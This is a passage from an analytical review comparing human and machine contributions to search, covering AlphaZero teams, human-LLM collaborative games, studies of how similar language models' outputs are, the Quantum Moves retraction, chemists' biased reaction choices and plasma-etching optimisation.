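The team beat AlphaZero on every set, but it also did ten searches per puzzle to AlphaZero's one. Zahavy and colleagues therefore compared varied teams with repeated searches by player 0 alone, using a smaller version of the system on the Lichess puzzles. The varied teams solved more at every team size and search budget. This is the kind of control that the Maia experiment lacks, and it credits the variety itself. Still, Stockfish 15 solved more puzzles than the practical team on all five sets with a similar amount of time, so switching to a differently designed engine would have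 helped more than diversifying this one. (Stockfish had verified the solutions to some of the puzzles, which may flatter it.)

In matches against AlphaZero from 74 lopsided openings, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Assigning each opening to the player with the best record in it raised the lead to 50, and choosing with hindsight would have raised it to 60. Player 0, which received no bonus for being different, thus accounted for about 30 of the 50 points, possibly because it had trained against varied teammates. Luck in training may also have contributed, since the researchers had the resources for only one full-scale training run of each system.

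The selector came much closer to perfect selection here than in the Maia team. Its task was easier. It used hundreds of earlier games against the same opponent to choose one player per opening, whereas the selector for Maia and Leela had to decide between them each time they disagreed.

People contributed to this project by composing the puzzles. The smaller AlphaZero solved only 4% of the Penrose set, which consists largely of blocked positions that people can recognise as draws. When the researchers let it start practice games from those positions, without giving it the answers, it solved 96%. After practising on only some of the positions, it solved 88% of held-out variations, but just 12% of held-out puzzles that came from a different original position. The human-made positions widened the search by taking self-play to positions it rarely reached, although the researchers did not test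 whether randomly generated odd positions would have done the same.

Later work has tried other ways to produce variety. Repeating the training from different random seeds is unreliable. *PopGen* (2026) trained groups of four policies by self-play on a task where two partners must meet at one of four landmarks. Only one group in five covered all four landmarks, and in another group all four policies settled on the same one. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) enforces variety with an archive of strategies. A new strategy enters the archive if it is unlike the existing ones. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it outperforms it.

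In *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks for the opening, middlegame and endgame, which made it easy to select a network with a fixed rule based on the board position. The combination gained about 122 Elo points over a single network in the same search program. It had no human-like partner and did not need to judge whose move was better.

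People make the final selection in DeepMind's later work on puzzles. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), further training raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles among those generated from 0.22% to 2.5%. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) describes how the researchers used a program to filter about four million generated positions and sent a booklet of the best to chess experts, who praised some and called others unrealistic.

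In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether variety drawn from people has special value. They trained copies of a small chess language model on the games of individual grandmasters, then combined the five strongest copies, with a learned router as the selector. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combination scored 15 percentage points more than the original model, while the best single copy scored 11.5 points more than the original. The combination also beat control versions of the same size, whose five copies had trained on the same pool of games shuffled at random.

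Coherent human styles were therefore more useful than arbitrary subsets of human games, although no version included a self-taught model. The players were also weak. The individual copies forfeited roughly 13% to 22% of their games by making an illegal move, and blocking such moves raised the scores of the five strongest by 11 to 15 points. Some of the combination's advantage could come from making fewer illegal moves.

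## Experiments with people and language models searching together

The chess experiments used programs in place of people, but in three experiments from 2025 and 2026, real people and language models took turns in the same search, each starting from what earlier players had left. Mixed groups did best in a word game but did worse than people-led groups in a drawing task. In a storytelling task, their stories became more varied but were not rated higher. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how each experiment decided which candidates to keep.

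### A word game with a reliable selector

Li and colleagues' hidden-word game lasted ten rounds of ten guesses. Each game used one of ten hidden words, such as "harbor" or "satellite". A guess's score depended on how close it was to the hidden word in an embedding, and the hidden word would have scored about 202. After the first round, players saw the best earlier guess as a hint.

The researchers ran about 200 games with each kind of group. The human groups drew on 210 people, with a different person playing each round. Another 179 people each played a whole game alone. The mixed groups drew on 114 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each mixed game, people played about five rounds and the model played about five, in random order. The people did not know that an AI might be playing.

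| Who played | Unique guesses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 58% | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 37% | 72.8 |
| Gemini | 37% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 64.1 |

The mixed groups scored higher than the human groups, which scored higher than people playing alone. The mixed groups therefore achieved synergy, unlike the average team in the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

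The share of unique guesses is a poor measure of useful diversity here. Adding GPT-5.1 to Gemini raised the score without raising the share of unique guesses, while raising Gemini's temperature increased that share without improving the score.

The players' strategies help explain these results. Li and colleagues had another language model classify each round, and it labelled 99% of the AI-only rounds as refinements of the hint. When the hidden word was "compass", for example, the AI-only games clustered around groups of words such as musical instruments. People tried other categories when the hint had a low score and stayed closer to it when the score was high. Gemini refined hints regardless of their score, and its games stopped improving after about the fifth round.

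The rules reward this kind of exploration because only the best guess becomes a hint (t = 1 and f = 0 in the selector formula). A person who makes nine bad guesses loses only those guesses, and a good tenth can move the game to a better region, which Gemini then refines. In the mixed games, people scored about as well as they did in human groups, while Gemini scored much better than it did alone. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini changed its behaviour, but better hints could have raised its scores even if it played as before.

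The human groups caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so adding Gemini to a group of people made the search faster but didn't clearly improve the final result. As with human seeds, the added speed matters most when each trial is expensive.

Li and colleagues also tried giving Gemini the full history of guesses, a word of advice from the previous player, or several sentences of advice. None of these changed its performance significantly, but they changed only what players passed on to each other. A stronger test would be to instruct Gemini to abandon a category when the score is low, or to replace some of the hints with random words as a matched-noise control. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from people's judgement about where to look next.

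The statistical tests also treat every round as independent, although rounds within a game build on each other and there were only ten hidden words, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported margins.

Other kinds of AI can play this game better than a language model. A program with a copy of the embedding could check the scores of its first few guesses against all 663,273 words in the vocabulary, and would probably find the hidden word within a handful of guesses. The experiment therefore shows that people help language models that guess by association, but not that they help AI search in general.

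### Directing a drawing

In the second experiment, mixing people and AI worked less well. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied people who direct an AI programmer in ordinary language. The full project included 20 experiments with 737 people. At each step, an instructor compared a reference picture of an animal with the current drawing and described what to change. GPT-5 then wrote code that produced a new drawing, and a selector chose between the new drawing and the previous one. Separate human raters judged how closely the drawings resembled the reference.

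In the main comparison, either people or GPT-5 acted as both instructor and selector in chains of 15 steps. The drawings were about equally good after the first step. The human-led drawings then improved by up to 23%, while the AI-led drawings got worse.

Human diversity does not explain the advantage. When ten people each worked through whole chains alone, their results were almost exactly as good as those from chains passed from person to person.

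The next table shows the average ratings over the last three steps. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences Hu and colleagues report between conditions.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| Person | Person | about 2.70 |
| Person | None | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | about 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | None | 1.68 |
| Random mix, 75% human | Random mix, 75% human | 2.23 |
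| Random mix, 50% human | Random mix, 50% human | 2.02 |
| Random mix, 25% human | Random mix, 25% human | 1.85 |

The random mixes beat GPT-5, though not significantly when people took only a quarter of the turns. All of them did worse than people-led chains. They even fell short of a weighted average of the two, which would have been about 2.2 for the half-and-half mix. (The human-led chains were already teams in one sense, because GPT-5 wrote all the code. Hu and colleagues did not test people drawing without AI.)

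These chains, unlike the word game, had no reliable score for rejecting bad contributions. The selector could always keep the old drawing, so the ratings would not have fallen if the selector had agreed with the raters. But the ratings did fall in the AI-led chains, and removing GPT-5's selection step from those chains made almost no difference.

Yet GPT-5 was a useful selector when people gave the instructions. Those chains scored 2.88, compared with 2.26 without a selector. GPT-5 may select drawings using the same preferences that shape its instructions, and so approve its own mistakes while catching those made by people. It kept 38% of the drawings made from human instructions, while human selectors kept 66%.

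The best division of labour was therefore for people to give directions and GPT-5 to choose between the results. This arrangement's lead over the all-human one was not statistically significant, but it needs less human time.

Whether people made these searches more diverse depends on the measure. When Hu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the instructions for each animal and compared the averages, the human instructions were more alike than GPT-5's, with a similarity of 0.84 against 0.78. But human instructions for the same animal varied much more, with a similarity of 0.40 against 0.64 to 0.76 for versions of GPT-5 limited to 10, 20 or 30 words. Human instructions also covered a less predictable range of topics.

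These results are compatible. People used general phrases that could apply to any animal, such as "make the body bigger", but they asked for different kinds of change from step to step. GPT-5 described each animal in detail and kept describing it in much the same way. Its instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people. Limiting its word count did not improve the drawings, so length was not the only problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that people were better at noticing what was wrong with the current drawing. If so, people helped by directing the search towards fixing particular faults, and the variety in their instructions was a by-product.

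Human raters also judged success, which may favour human instructors, since people can probably predict better than GPT-5 what other people will consider a good likeness. When GPT-5 rated the drawings instead, there was no overall difference between human-led and AI-led ones, and the AI-led ones were rated higher in the early steps. GPT-5 may have used a different standard, or it may be worse at detecting the differences. An independent measure of similarity to the reference picture would help to separate these explanations. Human judgement is the right standard for drawings that people will use, but the result may not carry over to searches with an objective goal, such as a faster algorithm.

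### More varied stories that were not better

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, measured variety and quality separately. They compared three networks, one containing only people, one only GPT-4o and one a mixture. Each network had 25 positions arranged in a grid. In each of 25 rounds, the person or GPT-4o at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every network began with the same story, in which John cannot find his key and then discovers that his cat has been playing with it. Another 94 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

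The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first, but their diversity fell by 0.034 over the experiment. Diversity in the mixed network started near the human-only level and rose by 0.098, ending above that of the AI-only network. GPT-4o tended to discard the original story and drift towards a few themes, such as space, while people kept John, the cat and the key. People had moved the search to new areas in the word game, but here they kept it connected to the original story.

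The added variety did not produce better stories. Average creativity ratings were 3.57 for the AI-only network, 2.48 for the human-only network and 2.33 for the mixed one. By these ratings, synergy was −1.24, and even augmentation was slightly negative. The mixed network's ratings improved over time, but the AI-only network's improved more.

The diversity measure also has two weaknesses. It compares the distinctive words in each pair of stories, so two stories with the same plot in different words would look diverse. Mixing human and AI stories can also raise the average difference even if neither kind becomes more varied. For example, if two human stories differ by 0.82 on average, two AI stories by 0.86, and a human and an AI story by 0.95, an evenly mixed pool would average about 0.90, higher than either kind alone, because about half the pairs contain one of each.

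*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger version of the experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots, reports that mixed networks combined high creativity with the highest diversity, a more favourable result than the first experiment's. People's own stories also became substantially more diverse in mixed networks than in human-only ones. The first experiment had only one network of each kind, so chance could have influenced how each one developed.

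### How alike are different language models?

The larger story experiment also tested GPT and Claude together, which gave part of the benefit of adding people. Similarly, in the word game, a second model supplied about a third of the gain. Adding a second model may help less than adding people because different language models tend to produce similar answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

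The comparison with unrelated requests overstates the effect, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but a smaller one.

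Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the lack of a human baseline. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, so models that repeat it may be copying people faithfully. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. The study gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. When asked just to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

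If ten models each had an independent 95% chance of outputting "oak", all ten would output "oak" 60% of the time. A team that uses several models to generate seeds may therefore get far fewer distinct seeds than it expects.

Parikh also compared the models with records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be matched. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the answers of 23 models with human answers in 13 languages and found that the similarity generally persisted across languages.

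These tests measure what a model produces first, but in a search the model can be asked for something else. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified. A better prompt can make a model use its less common ideas more often, but this experiment is weak evidence that a better prompt adds new ones.

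### When AI makes people's work more alike

People may also add less variety if many of them take ideas from similar models. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned writers of short stories to receive no AI ideas, one idea or up to five. Access to AI ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas were less diverse with ChatGPT. This can happen if, for example, ten people each receive the same five varied suggestions. An individual might not notice the group's loss of diversity.

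A later experiment, reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), measures the effect of borrowing AI's ideas separately from the effect of borrowing its words. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and others wrote their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the centre of the others, so a lower number means a more diverse set.

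| Writers | No AI | AI refines the explanation | AI supplies ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

Ideas from AI made the metaphors more alike. AI help with the explanations had no significant effect on the metaphors, but the explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more diverse set than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. As in the drawing experiment, people contributed most when they set the direction and the AI worked out the details.

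Dong and Yakura then tried to replace the writers with simulated ones by giving three models each participant's background. The best simulation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. Asking the models to write in the simulated writers' native languages reduced similarity, but only to 0.528, which was still higher than in any human group. Raising the temperature reduced similarity only to about 0.50 before the text degraded. One model went lower at a temperature of 2.0, but 14% of its words were gibberish.

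Less diversity doesn't always make a search worse, because a search keeps only its best candidate, and that depends on both the average quality of the candidates and the spread in their quality. Suppose AI ideas raise the average quality of 100 candidates from 5.5 to 6 but reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of the 100 will average about 9.3 without the AI ideas and 8.5 with them. With a small enough drop in standard deviation, the best candidate would be better on average with the AI ideas. The similarity scores in these experiments measure diversity of meaning rather than spread in quality, so they can't show which set contains the best idea.

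In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI ideas raised the ratings of individual work but made the whole set less diverse, so individual writers have a reason to use AI ideas even when this reduces variety. An organisation that includes people in a search to add variety would therefore probably need to collect their ideas before showing them the AI's.

AI can also make people's ideas more varied. People in the mixed word games made more unique guesses than people in human groups. Youngblood and colleagues describe another experiment in which three AI players, trained by trial and error, joined the first generation of a group. The AI players introduced a counter-intuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it persisted through four later generations of people. People in these experiments built on an AI's moves as part of a shared search, whereas many people in the writing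 experiments took ideas from the same model for separate pieces of work. This difference may explain the opposite effects.

### Would newer models change the results?

The models in these experiments are now old. Shiiku and colleagues used GPT-4o. Li and colleagues used Gemini, released in June 2025, and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. GPT-5.1 did no better than Gemini, even with its reasoning set to medium effort.

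In the drawing task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.25 as instructor and selector, which closed more than half the gap between GPT-5 and people. Unlike GPT-5's drawings, its drawings did not get worse from step to step. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.81. Part of GPT-5's disadvantage came from the set-up, because in the main experiment it read the drawing's code while people saw the picture. Showing it only the picture reduced its deficit from about 1.0 to 0.59 and stopped its drawings from getting worse, but showing it both did not help. A more recent model might match people at this task, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

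The similarity between models has been more persistent. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's own answers, in line with the original result. Parikh's census includes models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Parikh scored each model in bits, by how surprising its answers are given everyone else's. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. The GPT series fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude's score recently rose from 1.19 for Sonnet 5 to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, though Fable 5.1 scored only 1.30. After adjusting for the size and type of model, Parikh found no clear trend across the whole panel.

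No outside team appears to have replicated any of the three mixed-group experiments, and Raja Marjieh and Nori Jacoby worked on all three. A replication with current models should measure skill and variety separately. If newer models have learned to abandon bad hints or spot faults in a drawing, people may no longer improve the result, even if the models' first ideas are as similar as before.

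## Human starting points compared with random ones

None of the experiments with language models replaced people's contributions with random ones. Researchers in physics and chemistry have made that comparison, because an optimiser can start from a human or random seed and the result is scored the same way. In the best-known case, the computer game Quantum Moves, the apparent human advantage came from a programming error. Later work with a second version found a smaller advantage that depended on the optimiser. In a study of chemists, random choices were more informative than human ones.

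### Carrying an atom with a laser

An optical tweezer is a tightly focused laser beam that can trap an atom. In Bring Home Water, a level of the game Quantum Moves, a fixed tweezer holds an atom, and the player uses a mouse to move a second tweezer to the atom, pick it up and carry it back. The screen shows the atom as a liquid that sloshes if the tweezer moves too abruptly.

A solution consists of the tweezer's position and strength at every moment. Its score, called fidelity, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the atom's final state matches the intended one. The researchers wanted a fidelity of at least 0.999, which quantum computing requires. Reaching that fidelity gets harder as the time allowed gets shorter, and it becomes impossible below a duration called the quantum speed limit.

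Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games*, compared about 12,000 plays by 300 people with the Krotov algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a seed to raise its fidelity. In about 740 million trials from random seeds built out of sine waves, the algorithm could not get below a duration of 0.29 (in the game's units), but it reached 0.20 when it started from players' solutions. The researchers then built seeds from three movements they had noticed in those solutions, and reached 0.19.

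The 2016 *Nature* paper claimed that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails" and credited them with exploring two strategies, one that stops the tweezer short of the atom and one that moves it past the atom. The game's designers had hoped for this kind of contribution. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015), an early paper on the project, suggested that players would be rational most of the time but would sometimes make "seemingly random errors or leaps of intuition" that sped up the search.

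### A simpler method and a wrong sign

In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, Sels (2017) tried a much simpler method called stochastic ascent. It divides the movement into, for example, 40 time steps and gives the tweezer a random position at each. It then visits the steps in random order, tries all 128 allowed positions at each one while holding the other 39 steps fixed, and keeps the best position. It repeats these sweeps until no single change helps.

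Sels estimates that finding a very good solution takes a few thousand trials. In the example Sels describes in detail, many runs needed about 20,000 evaluations, still far fewer than 740 million. A sweep took a few seconds on a laptop. The choice of seed hardly mattered; at one very short duration, 100 random seeds all ended with fidelities between 0.5311 and 0.5364. The published version, *Stochastic gradient ascent outperforms gamers in the Quantum Moves game* (2018), reports that the method beat every player.

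Sels also explained why players had done reasonably well. The problem is almost entirely classical, apart from a small fuzziness in the atom's starting state, so the best approach is the intuitive one of moving the liquid quickly without spilling it.

In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019), the computer scientist Allan Grønlund reproduced Sels's findings and also tested two standard methods, gradient ascent and a new version of the Krotov algorithm. Both started from uniform random seeds, needed about a thousand iterations and beat all the players. Gradient ascent also did at least as well as the original methods that started from the best player solutions.

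In *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems*, Mølmer and Sherson (2019), two members of the original team, replied that the critics had missed the point, because the players' solutions were valuable as seeds and nobody had claimed they were accurate by themselves. The distinction is fair, since a poor solution can be an excellent seed. But it does not explain why the team's Krotov algorithm did so badly from random seeds when Grønlund's did well.

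Grønlund obtained the original code and found the reason. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) reports that one formula had a minus sign where it should have had a plus. The program therefore adjusted the tweezer's strength in the wrong direction, gradually turning the tweezer off until it could no longer carry the atom. It had run this way on 1,961 random seeds, for six hours each. With the sign corrected, the program beat every player's solution, even though Grønlund ran it on only about 50 of those seeds.

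The comparison was also flawed because the team had improved the players' seeds with a different version of the program, which barely changed the tweezer's strength. Players had learned to use a strong tweezer, and this version left it strong, so their main advantage was that they had turned the tweezer on.

The claim about diversity also failed. When Grønlund plotted the players' raw solutions, nearly all of them used the strategy of stopping short of the atom. The optimiser had produced the second strategy by altering some of these solutions, partly to compensate for a weak tweezer whose strength it could not change. The original team sorted the solutions into strategies only after this step, so it credited the players with variety that came from the optimiser.

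*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the team's request, according to a note added to Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* (2016). The group behind the game reports in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that random seeds performed roughly on par with player seeds after the correction. It also concluded that the task had never been computationally complex.

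### The second game

The group had already launched a successor with new code. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues used it to study three problems in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (2020). For each problem, they ran the same gradient method from player seeds and from uniform random seeds, with equal computing resources. The method climbs to a nearby local optimum and stops.

The first problem was a new version of Bring Home Water, for which 536 players supplied about 32 solutions each. The problem has two good strategies. In the front swing, the tweezer starts on the near side of the atom and pulls it straight towards the target. In the back swing, it starts on the far side and first pulls the atom away, so that the fixed trap helps fling it back. The front swing needs about 17% more time than the back swing to reach a fidelity of 0.999.

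None of the 20,734 solutions from random seeds was a back swing, and only two fell in the gap between the two strategies. At a duration near the speed limit, about 13% of the player seeds led to a back swing. Jensen and colleagues, like the original team, sorted the solutions after optimising them, so these seeds may not have been back swings themselves, only close enough for the optimiser to reach one.

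However, the random seeds were a weak baseline. Each consisted of several hundred tweezer positions, one per time step, drawn independently. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a back swing requires the tweezer to stay on the far side of the atom for about 29 steps in a row. Each random position has a one in four chance of being there, so the chance of 29 in a row is less than 1 in 10^17. The seeds are extremely diverse when compared step by step, but the atom is too slow to follow such rapid jumps, so it probably responds to nearly all the seeds in much the same way.

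Grønlund reports that gradient ascent found both strategies from uniform random seeds in the first game's version of the problem. Finer time steps may also explain why the results here differ from Grønlund's.

Jensen and colleagues then tried random seeds that hold each position for longer. When each seed had four or fewer positions, 1% to 3.5% of the seeds led to a back swing. By the earlier seeding formula, one player seed was worth about 4 to 14 of these random ones. The optimiser had roughly 13 minutes or more per seed, so a player seed gave a real but small saving of about 40 minutes to three hours of computing.

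Better random seeds might remove even this advantage. Both strategies consist largely of steady movements, so Jensen and colleagues expect random seeds made of a few straight-line movements to do far better. They did not test this. Such seeds would be a closer matched-noise control, because a player's hand also moves smoothly.

A different optimiser removed the advantage altogether. Stochastic ascent found both strategies from uniform random seeds, and reached the same speed limits as the gradient method did from player seeds. It can escape many local optima because it tries every position at a given time step, including those on the far side of the atom. (It also had an easier task, because the researchers fixed the tweezer at full strength and did not require smooth movements.)

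The other two problems involve a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of very cold atoms that behaves like a single quantum object. The task in Splitting is to divide the cloud in two, and the task in Shake Up is to shake it into a particular excited state.

| Problem (players) | Gradient method, player seeds | Gradient method, random seeds | Stochastic ascent, random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring Home Water (536) | Finds both strategies | Finds only the slower strategy | Finds both strategies |
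| Splitting (193) | Finds the best strategy | Finds the best strategy | Works only at longer durations |
| Shake Up (266) | Best at some durations | Best at other durations | Fails |

Splitting has only one good strategy, and it is easy to find. Player seeds and random seeds led to the same best results, but about 11% of the results from player seeds had a fidelity below 0.9, compared with 18% of those from random seeds. Stochastic ascent did badly on both condensate problems. It is fast on Bring Home Water because it can calculate the effect of each tweezer position once and reuse the result, but it can't do this for a condensate because the atoms affect one another.

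Shake Up is the hardest problem and gives the best evidence that people widened the search. It has at least four strategies, each best for a different range of durations. Player seeds gave the best results at around 0.85 milliseconds and above 0.98 milliseconds, and random seeds did so in between. Random seeds also reached a fidelity of 0.99 slightly sooner, at 0.939 milliseconds against 0.969. Using both kinds of seed therefore covered the range better than either alone, although some of the best results came from only a few runs. Jensen and colleagues did not test whether doubling the number of random seeds would have filled the same gaps, and they doubt that they found the best possible solutions.

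People helped more when the optimiser could run only a few times. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples of solutions and estimated the speed limit from each one. On Shake Up, 30 runs from the most promising player seeds gave an estimate within 20% of the best known value 95% of the time. Thirty runs from random seeds did so 7% of the time, and reaching 95% took 260 runs.

This gain came partly from extra computing, because players had already improved many of those seeds on their own devices, and partly from choosing the most promising seeds first. Choosing the most promising random seeds helped much less. Even without these advantages, player seeds beat random ones in small samples on all three problems. This fits the theoretical prediction that human seeds are most valuable when each trial takes a lot of resources.

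### Chemists' habitual choices

Trials are slow in chemistry, where a single reaction can take a day. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested chemists' choices in a search for new crystals. The recipes combine metal oxides with organic molecules called amines, which affect the crystal's structure. A reaction succeeds if it yields a crystal large enough for X-rays to reveal that structure.

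Chemists had used some amines far more than others. The most popular 17% of the 415 amines in a database of published structures appeared in 79% of the structures. Notebooks from the researchers' own laboratory showed similar habits. Three students had run 557 reactions of one type over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe.

Jia and colleagues found no sign that the amines popular with chemists were more likely to work than others. They chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or absent from the database, all commercially available at similar prices. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in total, choosing the pH and the amount of amine at random. The students who scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference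 small enough to be chance.

The researchers then trained machine learning models to predict which reactions would succeed. They trained one set on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, covering the same 37 amines. They tested both sets on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best model trained on random choices was right 79% of the time. The first model identified 19 of the 41 successful reactions, and the second identified 35.

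The random data covered the possible conditions more evenly. Beyond the ten nearest neighbours, reactions in the random set were further apart on average than those in the human set. The random reactions were also closer on average to the test reactions.

The test had a weakness. Its reactions were random too, so the model trained on random conditions was tested on the same kind of reactions it had learned from. Of the 110 test reactions, 69 failed, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. An accuracy of 69% is only about 6 percentage points above that baseline, and 79% is about 16 points above it.

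The ten-point gap also depends on comparing the best type of model for each dataset. In Jia and colleagues' supplementary results, the random data gave higher accuracy with four of the seven models, and the human data with the other three. With the model that worked best on the human data, accuracy was 71% for the random data and 69% for the human data. The random data also gave a higher AUC, a measure of how well a model separates successes from failures, with six of the seven models. The random data's advantage is therefore fairly consistent but probably smaller than ten points.

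In a follow-up experiment, the researchers carried out 100 reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The model trained on human choices was right about 16 of its 20 reactions, and the model trained on random choices was right about 12 of its 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices predicted such successes. It was right about 26 of 60, with at least one success for every amine. The human data thus supported slightly more reliable predictions for two amines, while the random data led to successes with six others that the human-trained model had missed.

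*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes chemists' preference for established conditions as a rational way to make success likely, even though it limits what models can learn from the results. Running more experiments does not necessarily solve this problem. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 automated experiments, but people chose the reagents partly for cost and availability, and most of the reactions had already failed for the chemist who submitted them.

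### Aim and spread

The players and the chemists both searched more narrowly than random sampling would have. This could help the players, because carrying an atom resembles carrying water, so their habits led them towards smooth movements that an optimiser could improve. But the chemists' habits excluded promising options without making success more likely, because an amine's popularity was a poor predictor of whether it would form a crystal.

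The studies also had different goals. Jensen and colleagues wanted the best solution to one problem, whereas Jia and colleagues wanted data that would help a model predict many reactions. Spread matters more for the second goal, because the model can learn even from a failed reaction. A chemist who needs one crystal quickly might still do well to use a familiar recipe.

The random choices also involved human judgement. Jia and colleagues ruled out conditions that could not work and made values near the published recipe more likely than distant ones. Jensen and colleagues improved their random seeds using what they knew about how quickly the atom responds. In both cases, people helped by deciding what to randomise and within what limits, which takes much less effort than supplying thousands of seeds. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, who conceived the chemistry study, write in *Rolling the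 dice again* that random sampling is better than relying on people to choose experiments, but is not the best method.

If nobody knows whether human habits suit a problem, using both kinds of seed can work better than using either alone. In the earlier example, each human seed has a 10% chance of success on half of all problems and no chance on the rest. If each random seed has a 2% chance on every problem, 40 human seeds succeed on 49% of problems, 40 random seeds on 55%, and 20 of each on 63%. In the mix, the human seeds solve most of the problems that suit them, and the random seeds still have a chance on problems where everyone's intuition is wrong.

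## Experts steering optimisers, laboratories and schedulers

The game players and chemists described so far supplied seeds or data and took no further part in the search. An expert can also work alongside an optimiser by running the first experiments, stating beliefs or choosing among the optimiser's proposals. The clearest gain came from an engineer who narrowed the search. Where widening the search helped, random choices sometimes helped too.

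### An engineer hands over to an algorithm

Chip makers etch tiny holes into silicon wafers with plasma, a gas of charged particles. Engineers developing an etching process look for a recipe, a set of values for pressure, power, gas flow, temperature and other controls. One test costs more than a thousand dollars, so engineers typically try about a hundred recipes out of possibly many trillions.

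Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned this search into a game on a simulator. Three senior and three junior engineers set 11 controls to try to make a simulated hole meet targets on six measurements. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. These prices cover wafers, measurements and machine time, but not the engineers' pay. The winner, a senior engineer, met the targets for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress.

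Three Bayesian optimisers then played 100 games each, starting from 32 random recipes and no knowledge of the process. Only 13 of the 300 games cost less than the expert's, and 11 of them came from the same optimiser. The researchers stopped most games once the cost exceeded the expert's, but they let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

After the first 32 recipes, the optimisers tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 per recipe, while the engineers averaged four per batch, or about $1,250 per recipe. This handicap makes the optimisers a somewhat weak baseline, but it can't explain a cost of $739,000.

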